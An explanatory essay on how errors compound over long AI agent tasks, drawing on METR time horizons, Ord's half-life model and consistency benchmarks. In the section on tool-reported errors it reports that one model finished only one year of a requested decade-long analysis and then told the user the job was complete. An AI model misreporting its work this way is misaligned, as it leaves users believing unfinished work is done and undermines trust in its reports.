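The formula covers a single tool call, but a model working on a long task may make hundreds, many of which depend on earlier results. Critics expect small errors to build up until failure is almost certain. Supporters of tools and training reply that a model can notice a mistake and go back and fix it, as a person would.

### Small errors over many steps

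Suppose a task has n steps, every step has to be right, and the model gets each one wrong with probability e, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

At 99% accuracy per step, 100 steps succeed only about 37% of the time.

This assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. If it catches and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage, the probability becomes

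(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

When r is 90%, one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. The table shows results for other values of r, still with 99% accuracy per step.

| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing 90% of errors lets the model take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, but it does not remove the limit on task length. Repairs can also do harm. If a model makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of them, it has about a 90% chance of completing 100 steps with no errors left. If it also spoils one correct step in a thousand by "correcting" it, that chance falls to 82%.

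Real errors are not independent either. Suppose a model attempts 100-step tasks, makes no errors on nine tasks in ten, and gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but without any repairs it completes 90% of the tasks, instead of the 37% it would complete if its errors were independent.

How many errors a model repairs depends partly on whether anything signals them. A model that looks up the wrong exchange rate in step 3 gets no warning, so it can do the next 97 steps correctly and still report the wrong total.

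### How long a task models can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour, and METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

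This progress is strong evidence against the claim that small errors must ruin long tasks. If a model had a 50% chance of getting through each hour of work, it would finish a 27-hour task about once in 134 million tries. Models must now make far fewer lasting errors per hour of human work, though we can't tell from the time horizon whether they make fewer mistakes or repair more of them.

The trend is more certain than the exact lengths. METR treats the human time for each task as known, although some tasks have few or no successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Tasks that take humans longer are also not always harder for models. In *On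 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and all are self-contained with clear criteria for success, so they are tidier than ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own research work. At 80% success, the METR-based task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-based lengths from models' general benchmark scores, so part of the gap may come from that method. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to apply the 27 hours to office work in general.

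### A half-life for success

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its success rate then falls the way a radioactive substance decays:

success rate = (1/2)^(t / T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the model's time horizon, which Ord calls its half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. A model with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

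The formula also gives the task length for any other success rate p:

length = T × ln p / ln 0.5

For 80% success, this is about a third of T. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered this ratio of about a quarter close enough to a third, given how noisy the data were. By his account, his curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own and needed one adjustable number instead of two, but he had not run a formal statistical comparison.

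People's results did not fit a constant failure rate. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for 6 hours), but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different abilities.

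In February 2026 he gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second number, k, to the formula:

success rate = (1/2)^((t / T)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and that it was about 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as its horizon, an AI model with a k of 0.6 succeeds about 20% of the time, compared with 6% if its failure rate were constant.

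A falling failure rate might mean that models recover from mistakes, but it would also appear if some tasks were easier than others. Models would fail the hard tasks early, so most of the remaining attempts would be on easy ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives figures that support the second explanation. Among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, it would succeed all six times on only one task in 64.

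Other evidence suggests that a long history can make each step harder. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of web-browsing models whose success rates fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history, even though the model still had the information it needed. The models lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. In long programming sessions, models also reread files and repeated calls that had already failed, and they didn't recover even though they had the error messages.

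### The length for 99% success

Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most work. The next table applies both of Ord's formulas to a model with a horizon of 27 hours. It is only an illustration, because the value of k comes from earlier models and METR's newest tasks are different.

| Success rate | Task length with a constant failure rate | Task length when k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
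| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The two formulas differ by a factor of more than 16 at 99% success. Fit to the data is not enough to determine which estimate is right. METR's own curve fits about as well as Ord's revised one, but Ord estimates that it gives a task length for 99% success 20 times as long.

Measuring that length directly would take many short tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. METR's usual evaluation has roughly 1,000 runs, spread over tasks of very different lengths. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the measurement, because if 1% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect model would score 99%.

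METR expects the task length for 99% success to grow about as fast as the lengths for 50% and 80%, which have grown at similar rates. If it does, and the 3.6-month doubling continues, models would reach 99% success on 27-hour tasks in about 22 months under the constant rate, or about 37 months if k stays at 0.6. Both estimates depend on a part of the curve that nobody has measured well.

### Succeeding every time

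Repeating the same task measures consistency more directly. Yao, who led the work on ReAct, and others built τ-bench in 2024, a test in which a model handles requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. They scored it with pass^k, the chance that k tries at the same task all succeed. If a model succeeds in c of n tries at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from the c successes. The final score is the average over all tasks. A model that succeeds in four tries out of five scores 80% for one try, 60% for two (6 of the 10 possible pairs) and zero for five. The similar-looking pass@k, the measure Lin and Xu used, needs only one success in k tries.

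Two later tests report both scores. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks across 32 applications. One task is to mark homework that students have sent by email. The best model averaged about 20 rounds of tool calls per task. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), experienced accountants wrote 160 bookkeeping tasks, each with a list of required facts or figures. An attempt passed only if its answer contained all of them.

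The table compares these results with those that Saeidi and colleagues obtained on τ-bench's shop tasks with an older open model.

| Test and model | Tries | Average success | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 43.5% | not reported | 20.9% |
| Toolathlon, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 29.9% | 41.7% | 17.6% |
| Toolathlon, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
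| APEX-Accounting, Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| APEX-Accounting, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5 | 8 | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |

Models are much more consistent than they would be if every try had the same chance of success. If Qwen2.5-72B had a 43.5% chance of solving each τ-bench task on each try, it would have solved only 1.6% of them five times in a row. But on every test, models solve many tasks on some tries and fail them on others.

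These scores don't show clearly whether consistency rises as fast as average accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 11 more Toolathlon tasks at least once than its predecessor, but only 3 more every time, so most of its progress was on tasks it could not yet solve reliably. On APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5 more than doubled both of Claude Opus 4.8's scores, but the number of tasks solved every time rose only from about one to about three. The scores are low partly because Benchek and colleagues kept only the hardest sets of tasks after finding that leading models did well on the original 599.

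There is a similar gap between occasional and reliable success on very long tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Of METR's 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than 8 hours, Cotra says the model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

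The best evidence over a longer period comes from METR's 2025 study, in which the horizon at 50% success doubled every 212 days and the horizon at 80% success doubled every 213 days. Consistency at those levels improved about as fast as average ability, so the 80% horizon stayed shorter than the 50% horizon by about the same ratio. Whether the horizon at 99% success follows the same trend is unknown.

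A developer may be able to make a model more consistent without much change in its average success rate. Saeidi and colleagues analysed the model's failed attempts and added helper language models to address the most common faults. Qwen2.5-72B's average on the shop tasks hardly changed, from 43.5% to 44.2%, but the share it solved five times in a row rose from 20.9% to 27.0%. That is only about seven more tasks, so the gain may partly be luck.

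### Errors that a tool reports

If models recover well from reported errors, a failed call should do little harm. The software Li and colleagues used ends a run on an error by default, but they changed it to return the error message to the model instead. Across models, they found no significant link between how often a model's calls failed and how many tasks it completed. But most models did worse in runs with a failed call than in runs without one, and the difference was largest for GPT-5.

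Both findings can be true. A model that explores more may cause more errors and learn from them, so a high error count doesn't mean the model is bad. For any one model, a hard task may cause both the failed calls and the final failure. So neither comparison shows how much damage a failed call does. Kokane and colleagues' experiment, in which helpful error messages raised the number of completed requests, provides more direct evidence.

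One of Li and colleagues' transcripts shows a model facing both kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the best of ten saved versions of an AI model, fill in its test results on a description page and upload everything to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The researchers had planted mistakes in the testing program, which reported errors when it ran. Claude got past these and picked the right version. But it didn't upload the images the description page needed, and no tool reported that anything was missing. It failed the task after 47 tool calls.

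Other failures were just as easy to miss. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 91 rows of a table of developers' work that should have had 116. Grok Code Fast 1 was asked to analyse hit songs for every year of the 1940s. It finished only 1940, then wrote to the user that the job was complete and that the same steps would work for the other years. All these scores and transcripts are from 2025, and the strongest models of December 2026 are much more capable, but the failures do show why counting failed calls is a poor way to measure reliability.

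### Errors that no tool reports

More recently, in APEX-Accounting, Benchek and colleagues had a language model classify the main failure in each of 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1.

| Main failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 53 |
| Gathering information | 10 |
| Following instructions | 8 |
| Planning and self-correction | 3 |
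| Using tools | 0 |

Despite the zero, the models still made mistakes in their part of tool use. In 16 of the 53 reasoning failures, the model chose a wrong way to filter, combine or total the data. If it sent that choice to a spreadsheet tool, the call was valid but wrong, which is the kind of error Marcus and Davis had in mind. In 6 of the information failures, the model didn't search widely enough. The models had largely stopped making errors that a tool would reject, leaving those that it would accept.

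In 7 of the 74 attempts, the model worked something out correctly and then dropped or contradicted it later. Muse Spark 1.1, for example, calculated the right way to divide a cost and then changed the shares. These errors arose partway through the task, after the tool use and reasoning for that step were finished. The simple formula doesn't account for them because it assumes that a finished step stays correct.

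A task about a law firm shows how a check can hide an error. Muse Spark 1.1 had to compare the firm's record of costs paid on behalf of clients with its main accounts. Both showed a balance of zero, so the model concluded that they agreed and the accounts needed no correction. But someone had recorded $23,500 of lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense, so the fees were missing from both balances. The model had found the bills but never opened the document that explained how to treat them. It made 41 tool calls and met 11 of the 24 requirements.

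Better handling of reported errors barely raised scores. Benchek and colleagues reran eight of the models in a harness that checked the arguments of each call, blocked repeated calls and returned an error when a model asked for an unavailable tool. The average score rose by 1.2 percentage points, or by 0.3 points without Grok 4.5, the only model with a clear gain. A larger token budget was not enough either, as three models scored slightly lower with no limit than with a limit of 5 million tokens.

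These results weaken the argument that models will correct their mistakes because tools report errors. Error reports are a good reason to expect recovery in programming, where faulty code often crashes or fails a test, but a much weaker one in accounting, where a wrong entry can look like a right one. To catch errors that tools don't report, a developer has to add something that exposes them, such as a checker or, when the steps are small enough, a vote at each step.

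### Planting errors and watching for repairs

Researchers could measure recovery from errors directly by stopping a strong current model partway through a long task, changing one earlier result, and letting the model continue many times from the same point. The change would produce an error message in some runs and, in others, a plausible but wrong figure that the model could discover by comparing it with another document. Researchers would also run the task from the same point with nothing changed, to measure how often the model wrongly changes a correct result.

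The tasks would come in several lengths, and their later parts would depend on the earlier ones but be no harder. That would separate the effects of length and difficulty, which METR's tasks combine. Researchers would run every task at least ten times and repeat the test with each new generation of models.

Critics would be right about long tasks if models rarely found the silent errors, and if the share they repaired stayed flat while their average scores rose. If newer models found most of these errors before finishing, without spoiling much correct work, errors would no longer build up as the simple formula predicts. A result in between would still give developers a figure for r, which they could use to work out how many steps to allow before something outside the model has to check the work.
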